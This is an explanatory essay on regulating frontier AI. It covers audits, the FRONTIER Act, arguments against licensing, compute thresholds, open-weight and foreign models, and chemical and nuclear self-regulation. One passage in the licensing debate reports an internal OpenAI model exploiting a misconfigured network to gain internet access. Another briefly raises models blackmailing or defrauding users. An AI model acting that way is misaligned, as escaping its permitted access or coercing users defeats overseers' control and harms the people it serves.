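That threat has to be strong, because the legal protection makes a lenient certificate more valuable. A developer that bought an easy audit would have much less reason to worry about being sued. The supervising agency would have to catch lax certifiers before an accident, when there may be little evidence that they were lax.

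Gillian Hadfield, who proposed the model registry, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have a more ambitious plan called regulatory markets. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every covered company would have to hire one. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and a regulator whose clients missed the government's targets would lose its licence.

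This might work well for self-driving cars, which crash often enough for the government to compare one regulator's clients with another's. It is harder to apply to Model A's biology risk. A private regulator whose clients have never contributed to an epidemic may be careful or just lucky, and the government can't wait for enough epidemics to find out. For rare disasters, the government would have to judge the regulator's tests and methods directly, which requires the experts that the market was supposed to replace.

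The law professor Stavros Gadinis proposes an independent standards board for AI. American accounting has one, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the rules that auditors check companies' accounts against. A common standard would make it harder for an AI developer and its auditor to agree on an easy test. The auditor could still apply the test leniently, so the standard works best alongside rules on who hires and pays the auditor.

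### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed of these designs is a federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9925. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The outside checks would depend on the developer's size, which the bill measures by revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years.

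| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by an IVO |

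Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model by the day it deploys the model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A large developer would also have to register with the Commerce Department each year.

In the yearly audit, an auditor checks whether the company followed its own rules. An IVO also judges whether those rules and the company's safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk that the model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident, or to over $1 billion in property damage. An IVO must assess both the models a company sells and those it uses only internally.

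The bill addresses the incentive problem in several ways. A yearly auditor and its client cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the client cannot make payment depend on the result. An IVO needs a licence from the Commerce Department, which must first find that the IVO is independent of the AI industry. The IVO sends each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate changes first. The department can order another assessment to check the findings. If a model that the IVO verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, the IVO loses its licence unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

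Still, the developer chooses its IVO from the licensed ones. People harmed by a model could not sue the IVO unless they could prove willful misconduct that caused a death or serious injury. This protection may be necessary to get anyone to take the job, since a single disaster could bankrupt an auditing firm. It also means that losing its licence is nearly the only penalty an IVO faces.

A developer that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million for each day of the violation, while one whose IVO finds its safeguards inadequate has to explain in writing what it will do. The bill does not directly require the developer to follow the IVO's advice, though the Commerce Department could perhaps add such a duty in its regulations, which must cover the "circumstances mandating corrective action". The bill also does not require a developer to have a favourable report before a release.

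The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power could reach beyond emergencies, because the bill defines the phrase as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A model with weak biology filters could arguably qualify today even if nobody was planning an attack. An ambitious secretary could probably use the definition to block a lot of models.

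To prevent a repeat of June, the bill would make this the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army, might avoid the rule. This gap could matter because the Fable letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users.

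The bill would also block states from imposing new duties on developers in safety disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so Model B would stay outside the law no matter how capable models of its size became.

The timetable supports the argument that companies move faster. The department would have 180 days to write the rules for IVOs, and the largest developers would have a year after it licensed the first IVO to hire one. The first compulsory assessment might therefore come a year and a half or more after the bill passed, whereas the companies that signed the accord promised to hire auditors within about three months. The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus on AI legislation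 "elusive" in September, and the bill will lapse in January along with the other bills now before Congress.

### Model A under the accord and the bill

Suppose Model A's developer has signed the accord. One of its internal controls, a biology test, produces the dangerous score. The internal team confirms that the test was sound, and the company adds filters that stop most dangerous requests but miss some.

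The outside auditor may be satisfied with the test, since it found the problem it was meant to find. The contract determines whether the auditor also examines the filters. If the auditor reports that they are too weak, the report goes to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes them. The accord sets no deadline for this and does not require the company to hold back the model in the meantime. Model A could go on sale before the auditor had started, and the public might never learn about the score.

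Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer needs an IVO only if its revenue over the past three years totals more than $5 billion and it has spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A developer with revenue of $2 billion in each of those years would meet the revenue condition, with a total of $6 billion. A company that had grown from $500 million to $1 billion to $2 billion would have a total of $3.5 billion and would not need an IVO, whatever it had spent.

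If the developer does not need an IVO, it publishes the results of its biology assessment and releases Model A the same day. It can redact parts of the results for public safety. The yearly auditor later checks whether the developer followed its framework, and finds nothing wrong if the framework allowed a release with these filters.

If it does need an IVO, the next question is whether the filters are good enough. The developer could raise the textbook argument again, and the bill would help by excluding information that is already public in a similar form. If the IVO disagrees and recommends stronger filters, the developer has 14 days to respond, and the IVO has seven more days to judge the response. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the IVO's opinion to the Commerce Department and publish a redacted copy of the report. Model A can stay on sale throughout this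 process.

If the IVO thinks the risk is imminent, it must refer the case to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then issue a provisional order taking Model A off the market, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and show adequate evidence for the order. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. The developer can challenge it in a federal court in Washington. If the developer keeps selling Model A despite the order, it can owe up to $10 million a day, and an executive who willfully breaks the order can go to prison for up to ten years.

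## The case against licensing frontier models

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would need evidence to take Model A off the market, and a court could reverse the decision. Many opponents of licensing would not give an official this power even with those limits. They include libertarians, open-source programmers and companies that compete with the largest developers. Few oppose all rules. Most would regulate what people do with a model, or strengthen the defences of anything an attacker might target with it.

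### Power in a few hands

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) attacked the paper by Anderljung and colleagues (2023) days after it was published. Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argues that because a frontier model is a general-purpose tool, nobody can guarantee that it is harmless, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used to write a blackmail threat. A regulator that insists on safety will therefore, in his view, have to keep the full model away from the public and let people use it only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT.

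The company's staff would keep the unrestricted version. They could retrain it, study its inner workings and use it to build the next model faster than outsiders could, which would increase the company's lead. Howard thinks these companies could end up stronger than any state if AI becomes as powerful as many supporters of licensing expect. The board that grants the licences would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world", and people who want power would try to get jobs there or steal the models.

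The events of June 2026 support the fear about the state. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, had warned that the June executive order would create an involuntary licensing system. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Supporters of a licensing statute see the same events as a reason for written criteria and appeals.

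Licences are harder to blame for the companies' power, since only a handful of companies build frontier models even without a US licensing statute. But a licence could still add to that power because much of its cost is fixed. If the safety file, tests and legal work cost $20 million, Model A's developer would spend 1% of its annual revenue on them, while a company with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. Thomas replies that taking part in regulation costs very little compared with frontier computing. That may be true of the direct cost, but a start-up can run out of cash during a three-month review, while a large company can keep selling its existing models.

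Howard would rather give everyone the full model. Most people are not criminals, so he expects the defenders to outnumber the attackers and find threats sooner. Relying on defenders works fairly well for software, where one person can find a flaw and everyone can install the fix within days, but less well for an engineered virus, because a single attacker can start an epidemic and a vaccine takes months.

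Howard also argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, since a model does nothing until someone uses it. However, Lorica (2026) recounts in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a badly configured network to get limited internet access. Howard could reply that OpenAI was using the model at the time. But a rule covering this kind of use would have to apply inside the developer's research operation, so it would still regulate development.

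### Cohere and the open-weight letter

Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI for banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries, has a commercial reason to worry about concentration. In the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (September 2026), chief executive Aidan Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few large American companies writing them. Amodei had just called for slower frontier development and asked Washington to relax antitrust law so that companies could work together on safety. Gomez told an investment summit in Toronto that any such request from a chief executive should put people on alert, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Les entreprises ne devraient pas s'autoréguler sur la sécurité en IA* (2026).

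Gomez's example of the credit rating agencies applies directly to licences. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules, so it designated three agencies, but it published no criteria for other firms to qualify. Gomez writes that there were still only three 25 years later, and that they then gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. The SEC did recognise a few others during those 25 years, but mergers brought the number back to three. Congress replaced the system with open registration in 2006, yet the same three agencies still dominate the market. An AI licensing law would therefore need published criteria from the start. The White House's framework has the flaw Gomez describes, because it is secret.

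Cohere also benefits from distrust of American suppliers. Five days after the letter that led Anthropic to shut off Fable, *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice* (Gomez, 2026) warned governments about depending on those suppliers. The warning was self-interested, but a Canadian business that had just lost access to Fable had good reason to agree with it.

The dispute also divides large AI companies. In July Jensen Huang of Nvidia organised a letter supporting open-weight models, which Cohere and most of the biggest AI companies signed. Anthropic was the exception (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). The letter argued that open-weight models make AI cheaper and give users more control over it (Hemmadi, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley’s defence of open AI models*). Open-weight models also create more customers for Nvidia's chips.

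Meta opposes any review before release. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports Meta's view that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. Meta would instead lend the government technical staff and partly trained models during training. Officials would see a model earlier than under most licensing plans, but they would have no new power to stop it. Meta's opposition is some evidence against the idea that licences would suit every large company, though incumbents could still try to write the rules in their own favour.

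### Regulating harmful uses

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supports "permissionless innovation". The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* defines this as letting people experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. Under this approach, Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality*, the government would enforce existing laws and encourage industry self-regulation through "soft law", usually guidance and standards without legal force.

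One argument for regulating the use of AI instead of licensing frontier models is that a government can enforce rules on use. Koonin's paper on AI regulation distinguishes the use of AI from the development of more capable systems. A country can set rules for how its own hospitals use AI, but dozens of countries and hundreds of institutions do frontier research, so no single government can decide which capabilities will exist.

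Under a use-based approach, Model A's developer could release it despite the biology score. Making a biological weapon would remain a crime, and the government could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Howard proposed something similar in 2023, under which anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would disclose it, and the riskiest connections would need safety checks in advance. A DNA check works whether the attacker learned the method from Model A, Model B or a textbook. But it fails if the attacker finds one careless supplier, which is a reason to check the model as well.

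Ball and Ramakrishnan see a more basic problem, which is that some dangers arise during training and the model's later users have little chance of noticing them. They argue that regulating users makes little sense if the model might blackmail or defraud them.

Rules on use can also burden more people than a licence would. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required companies to assess AI systems that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. This is a good argument against broad laws on use, but Thierer wants narrow ones.

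Lorica, a data scientist who is cautious about new regulation, would mostly apply existing laws sector by sector. But he also supports setting security requirements for training and giving independent evaluators access to developers' internal models, and he considers short delays to complete safety testing a reasonable compromise. Some opponents of licences would therefore accept much of what a licensing agency would do, as long as it could not withhold permission indefinitely.

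### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor classify licensing as nonproliferation, a policy of trying to keep powerful AI in few hands. They think nonproliferation suits AI badly because the knowledge needed to build a capable model is already widespread, criminals can ignore a licensing law, and governments have more data centres to watch as training gets cheaper. Instead, they want society to prepare for the harm that AI might do.

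Nonproliferation also creates single points of failure. If someone leaks the weights of a restricted model, a country that relied on the restriction may have few other defences. And if most businesses run on a few approved models, a flaw in one of them exposes all its users at once, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s.

Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They propose rewards for people who find software flaws, better security for hospitals and power grids, early warning systems and tighter control of dangerous biological materials. They would also encourage competition and open releases, though they concede that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. This part of their plan therefore depends on the forecast that such an AI is unlikely, which many supporters of licensing reject.

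The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but thinks that AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its makers did not expect, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. Holding back a release would therefore delay public access to similar abilities by only a few months. A longer delay would require a government to restrict open-weight models, and perhaps public access to capable models of any kind. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of intervention where the restrictions would stop.

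Opponents of licensing also recall that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software and sought access to private communications. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. The comparison with nuclear weapons also supports the opponents' case, because bomb-makers need enriched uranium and AI requires no material that is as hard to obtain.

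The value of a few months depends on what defenders can do in that time. Software companies can fix many flaws, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves see value in testing before release if it gives defenders a head start. A few months are much less useful against Model A's biology risk, because a country can't prepare for a new epidemic that quickly.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience has its own practical problem. Congress, federal agencies, hospitals and many others would all have to act, and so far Washington has done little. Relying on competent action in thousands of places is still consistent with doubting that the government can run one licensing office, because a hospital that fails to secure its computers doesn't weaken the DNA checks, whereas a failed licensing office could leave the whole country exposed.

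### What a compute threshold covers

Even a well-run licensing office can examine only the models that the law covers. Model B, trained with 5×10^25 FLOP, would need a licence under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP but not under one of 10^26, whatever its biology score.

Better training methods make this problem worse. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Model A took 3×10^26 FLOP, so a year later a developer could match it with 10^26, and soon afterwards with less. The new model would be just as dangerous as Model A but would not need a licence. After about 18 months, a developer could match Model B with less than 10^25 FLOP and fall below the European threshold too.

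The real rate seems to be close to this. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model equal to Model A could be trained with less than 10^26 FLOP after about 13 months. The paper's range of 5 to 14 months per halving would make that 8 to 22 months. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate had risen to about fourfold a year, which would make it less than ten months.

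Both are estimates of general progress, and progress in a particular ability such as biology could be faster or slower. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that uses extra compute on each answer. It outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics in 2024 but was almost certainly too small to meet the 10^26 threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047.

More models cross the thresholds as companies spend more on training. Based on CSIS figures from May 2026, a licence threshold of 10^26 would have covered three models, and a threshold of 10^25 about eighteen. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast in 2025 that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. The 10^26 forecast now looks high, since reaching even 45 models would require a fifteenfold increase in about two and a half years. But developers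 often keep their training compute secret, so the count of three may be too low.

An agency could lower its threshold as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, the threshold would have to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 in about two years, and the agency would then have many more models to examine. It could instead set the threshold relative to the largest model. The same paper projected that about 14 to 16 models a year would be within a factor of ten of the largest, which is a steady workload. But this threshold would rise with the largest model, so a model that matched Model A with less compute would fall below it even sooner than under a fixed threshold.

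Congress could instead require a licence for any model with a dangerous ability, whatever its size. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. A law could reduce this problem by requiring everyone to run the same tests, but it would still need a way to decide which of the many small models to test.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, published through the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2025, would base regulation on characteristics of the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Model A's developer would be covered if it spent just over half of its $2 billion revenue on such research and development.

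Regulators would no longer need to decide how to count the compute from a failed training run, or whether an updated Model A is a new model. The developer could report regularly on new capabilities and precautions, and promptly on any major decision. The rules could also cover matters that no test of Model A would reveal, such as whether a foreign spy has stolen an important training method.

They compare AI with drugs and finance. A drug usually stays the same after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve the product. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank's internal processes fail, so regulators watch the whole bank. A widely used AI service is more like the bank, because users keep finding new ways around its safeguards and a flaw in one model can affect others that the company builds with it.

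This approach allows regulation without requiring a licence for each model, and that regulation can be strict. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe possible rules ranging from disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face, without endorsing any of them. A company could even need a licence to operate.

A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion, but courts and regulators already deal with this trick in banking and labour law. Model B is a harder case, because the rule would not apply if a small company trained it for $50 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for that. As efficiency rises, a spending threshold would still cover the largest companies, but other companies could build equally dangerous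 models for much less than $1 billion.

### Open-weight and foreign models

A regulator can block Model B's release by refusing a licence if the developer is American and the threshold covers the model. But a foreign developer can publish the weights from abroad, and Americans can download them the same day. A foreign developer could also offer a closed model over the internet from foreign servers.

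Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, makes borders matter even less. BetaKit's *The new AI battle line is drawn* reports that Amodei, responding to the July letter, denied being against open weights but worried that Chinese developers were distilling American models. A foreign company could distill Model A after its release, and the copy might not have Model A's filters.

A permit for training would come earlier, but inspectors would have to find the training runs. Howard argued in 2023 that people could train large models together on ordinary gaming computers, so enforcement would eventually require surveillance of everyone's machines. Training a model the size of Model A this way is still far-fetched, because it would take about 62,000 A100 chips running for six months. If a home graphics card does a quarter of the work of an A100, the project would need about 250,000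 volunteers, and more if slow home internet connections waste time. If training efficiency triples each year, however, a developer could match Model A three years later with about 2,300 A100s in the same six months. Many companies and governments could afford that. Permits could therefore delay the first model with a dangerous ability much more effectively than the cheaper models that follow.

Thomas proposes to regulate the businesses that bring foreign models to American users. Cloud hosts, resellers and companies that build products on a foreign closed model could not offer that model until the SRO had certified its American version. Business use accounts for most of the volume and, in his view, much of the risk, but a terrorist could still use an uncertified supplier.

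The size of large models would help enforcement a little. By a common rule of thumb for training, Model B would have about 650 billion parameters. At one byte each, storing them would take the memory of nine A100s, far more than most people own. Someone who wanted to run the full model would probably rent the chips, so a cloud company might notice. But a company that rents out bare machines does not normally know which model a customer is running, and checking would mean inspecting the customer's private data. A patient user could also run a compressed version on cheaper equipment.

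For open-weight models, Thomas would rely on the supervising agency's register. If Model B failed the agency's tests, someone could propose a fix and pay for another test. The agency would have to test Model B with its safeguards removed, since anyone who downloads it can remove them. It would also have to deal with the many modified versions that users make. Since criminals could still download an unregistered model, the register would mainly prevent accidents in ordinary businesses, and it would deny those businesses some cheap models.

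Thomas expects the lasting solution to be mutual recognition, in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts the others' approvals. Google's white paper also supports this. It could spare Model A's developer a second set of tests in Britain. Mutual recognition would be much harder to arrange with China, whose filing system mainly tests for forbidden content, so American officials would learn little about the biology risk from a Chinese approval. Governments might also approve models with weak safeguards to attract developers, as some countries attract shipowners with lax rules. The agreement would therefore need common minimum tests and a right to stop accepting approvals from a country that tested badly. Even then, a developer in a country outside the agreement could publish a model's weights for anyone to download.

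## When industry self-regulation works, with evidence from chemicals, nuclear power and electricity

A country that attracts AI developers with easy tests gains at the expense of countries that test properly, and a company can similarly gain at the expense of more careful competitors. An industry body therefore has to stop its members from breaking the rules when doing so would be profitable. Chemical, nuclear and electricity companies have been trying to do this for decades, with very different results.

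### Why companies break rules they support

Suppose Model A's developer and a rival each have a new model ready and have promised to test it for three months before release. The table uses invented figures to show what each would earn, in millions of dollars, depending on who keeps the promise.

| | The rival tests | The rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A's developer tests** | Both earn 500 | Model A's developer earns 200, the rival 700 |
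| **Model A's developer releases early** | Model A's developer earns 700, the rival 200 | Both earn 400 |

Each of the two developers earns $200 million more by releasing early, whatever the other does. So both release early and earn $400 million each, although they would have earned $500 million each by keeping the promise. This is a collective-action problem, in which each member of a group gains by leaving the effort to others. Thomas thinks it is the main obstacle to AI safety.

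A penalty can change the result. Let g be the gain from cheating, p the chance of detection and F the penalty. A company that cheats gains g and loses p × F on average, so keeping the promise is at least as profitable if:

p × F ≥ g

In this example the gain from cheating, g, is $200 million. If cheats have a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty must be at least $400 million to deter them, which is a fifth of the annual revenue of Model A's developer. A fine of $1 million, the maximum for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act, would cost a cheat $500,000 on average, or 0.25% of the gain.

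F includes everything a company loses when it gets caught, such as customers, cheap insurance or the right to sell its product. A developer that kept selling Model A despite an order to stop couldn't hide the sales, so p would be close to 1, and 20 days of the FRONTIER Act's $10 million daily fines would cancel the gain. A developer that skips an internal test is much harder to catch. If p were only 5%, the penalty would have to be $4 billion, twice the developer's annual revenue. A regulator therefore needs good inspectors as well as the power to punish. Even then, a company about to run out of money may decide to take the risk.

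Companies that compete over many releases can sometimes keep a promise to test their models even if nobody penalizes them for breaking it. Suppose each company tests as long as the other does, but always releases early once the other has cheated. A company that cheats then gains $200 million on this release and loses $100 million on every later one. The promise holds if the companies value each release at least two-thirds as much as the one before it. A company that thinks its next model could decide the whole race will value later releases much less. The companies would also need a way to check whether their rivals had done the tests.

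### The threat of government enforcement

An industry body might choose to investigate its members too rarely. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) that enforces rules against fraud and tries to maximise its members' earnings. A broker invests a customer's money and can understate the return and keep the difference. To prevent this, the customer can rely on the SRO to punish such lies, or can pay the broker a large bonus for reporting a good return. If the SRO rarely investigates, customers have to pay the bonus and brokers earn more. The SRO still investigates a little, because otherwise too many customers would take their money elsewhere.

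The SRO behaves differently if the government can also investigate. The government sees how often the SRO investigates, then decides whether to add its own investigations. Government investigations are more expensive because the government has less information, and customers end up paying for them. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) turned the model into a game with points. In the main version of the game, a government investigation costs four times as much as one by the SRO.

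| Share of suspicious reports that the SRO investigates | What the government adds | Brokers' points | Customers' points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 8 | 6 |
| 32% | 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | Nothing | 11 | 13 |

Without a government, the self-regulatory organization (SRO) would investigate 32% of the reports, giving the brokers 17 points and the customers 7. With the government watching, the SRO does best by investigating 67%. The government would have investigated the same share by itself, so it has no reason to step in. Van Koten and Ortmann had people play the game, and the results supported the theory. But in two of their eight sets of payoffs, the SRO does better by investigating a little and leaving the rest to the government.

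An AI SRO may therefore be only as strict as the government would have been without it. If the supervising agency has so few experts that it would barely test Model A, the SRO can keep the agency away by doing just as little testing. The theoretical model also relies on the potential victims being customers, who can leave. People who catch an engineered virus may never have heard of the developer, so an AI SRO would have even less reason to protect them unless the government required it to.

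Ayres and Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), describe a way for the government to use companies' knowledge without giving up control. Under enforced self-regulation, which Braithwaite first proposed in 1982, each company writes rules for its own business and a government agency approves them or sends them back. The company's own inspectors enforce the rules and must tell the agency if managers overrule them. The agency can punish the company for breaking the rules it wrote. Ayres and Braithwaite would have the agency begin with advice and warnings, then move up to fines, prosecution and finally the loss of a licence. They expect most companies to cooperate early, knowing that harsher penalties would follow if they didn't.

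California's SB 53 has only part of this design. No official has to approve a developer's safety framework, so the developer can avoid violations by promising very little.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the chemical industry as a whole, and the share of Americans who viewed it favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme, and required all its members to join.

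*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a program with six codes and over 100 management practices but very little enforcement. The codes required companies to keep reducing pollution but set no amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

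King and Lenox tested the program with federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by how dangerous each chemical was, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. Companies that joined started out dirtier than average and then cleaned up more slowly than companies outside the program. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, but after 1990 only the non-members improved faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped by drawing attention to the companies that had not joined.

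The dirtiest companies may have joined because membership made them look like everyone else, a problem economists call adverse selection. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists it along with moral hazard, in which members relax once the group protects them, and free riding, in which companies benefit from a reputation that others improved.

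The program is also hard to evaluate because the companies that joined might have had more trouble cutting pollution anyway. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the members' slower progress was no longer statistically significant. That test depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a different approach to study 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for reasons a company might join Responsible Care that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. Their earlier draft gives the example of a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey that has to cut its pollution because of local pressure. This makes it cheaper for Dow to join the program, but it should not directly affect pollution at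 a Dow plant in Louisiana. If pollution at the Louisiana plant changes, the program is therefore more likely to be the cause.

They found that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled roughly four years of that decline. The exact size of the increase is uncertain. The draft, which used fewer plants and a somewhat different measure, found increases of 7% to 9% in only some versions of the analysis and no significant effect in others. Neither version of the study, nor King and Lenox's, found that the program reduced pollution.

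The result for accidents was more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, counted 304 accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimated that membership reduced such accidents by 69%, preventing about three a year for every 100 plants.

This estimate is less reliable than it looks. Member plants had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The 69% comes from a statistical model in which members would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants without the program, nearly four times the non-members' rate. The effect was significant only at the 10% level, a fairly weak standard, and was not significant at all for fatal accidents. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The program probably prevented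 some accidents, but it is hard to say how many.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for the difference between accidents and pollution. Safer plants have lower insurance and legal costs, and managers can often prevent accidents cheaply by being more careful. Reducing pollution can require expensive new equipment, and some of the pollutants were unregulated. In terms of the formula, the gain from ignoring the safety rules was small or negative, so gentle pressure from other chief executives could be enough. Similarly, an AI company has its own reasons to protect its model weights from thieves, but much less reason to delay a profitable release to protect strangers.

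These results apply to the program before 2002, when it did not require outside certification. The industry later added that requirement. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King discusses the research, cites a federal report that partly credited the research with improving the program.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the main independent study of INPO, describes an industry in which each utility had operated independently and many managers ran their reactors like coal plants. The accident made utilities realize that one badly run plant could endanger the whole industry's business. They cancelled nearly 100 planned or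 unfinished reactors after the accident, though rising costs and weak demand for electricity were also major causes.

For about its first five years, INPO inspected plants and sent the reports to the whole industry, but some member utilities did not act on them. After an internal review in 1985, it wrote tougher reports and graded each plant. It also stopped sharing the full reports with other utilities, so that plant staff would speak more openly to inspectors.

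The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It reports that by then INPO was sending teams of about 20 people to inspect each of the country's 66 nuclear sites for two weeks every two years. A third of each team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's and had a budget of $99 million in 2010.

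Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the heads of all 26 utilities and told them every plant's grade, from one (the best) to five. Anyone whose plant got a four had to explain it on the spot. A five meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, INPO publicly congratulated the plants with the top grade, which a former utility executive compared to winning an Academy Award. A chief executive could easily ignore a critical report from a junior inspector, but it was much harder to defend a dangerous plant in front of 25 peers.

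Utilities also paid higher insurance premiums for plants with worse grades. They insured their plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company they owned together, which could also stop insuring a utility that left INPO. An accident at one plant would use up money that belonged to the other utilities, so each had a direct financial interest in how well the others ran their reactors.

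But in the most famous case, INPO also needed the government. From December 1984, it reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. It sent more inspectors and increasingly blunt letters, but the company did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then condemned the company's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs. Rees calls the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" because utilities knew that INPO could call on it to step in.

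The nuclear industry's performance improved. In the early 1980s, a typical reactor produced 63% of the electricity it could have generated and shut down automatically seven times a year. By 2010 it produced over 91% and usually had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' exposure to radiation had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level.

It is uncertain how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every utility joined at about the same time, so researchers can't compare members with similar plants outside INPO, as they did for chemicals. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's lid, a danger that both INPO and the NRC had missed.

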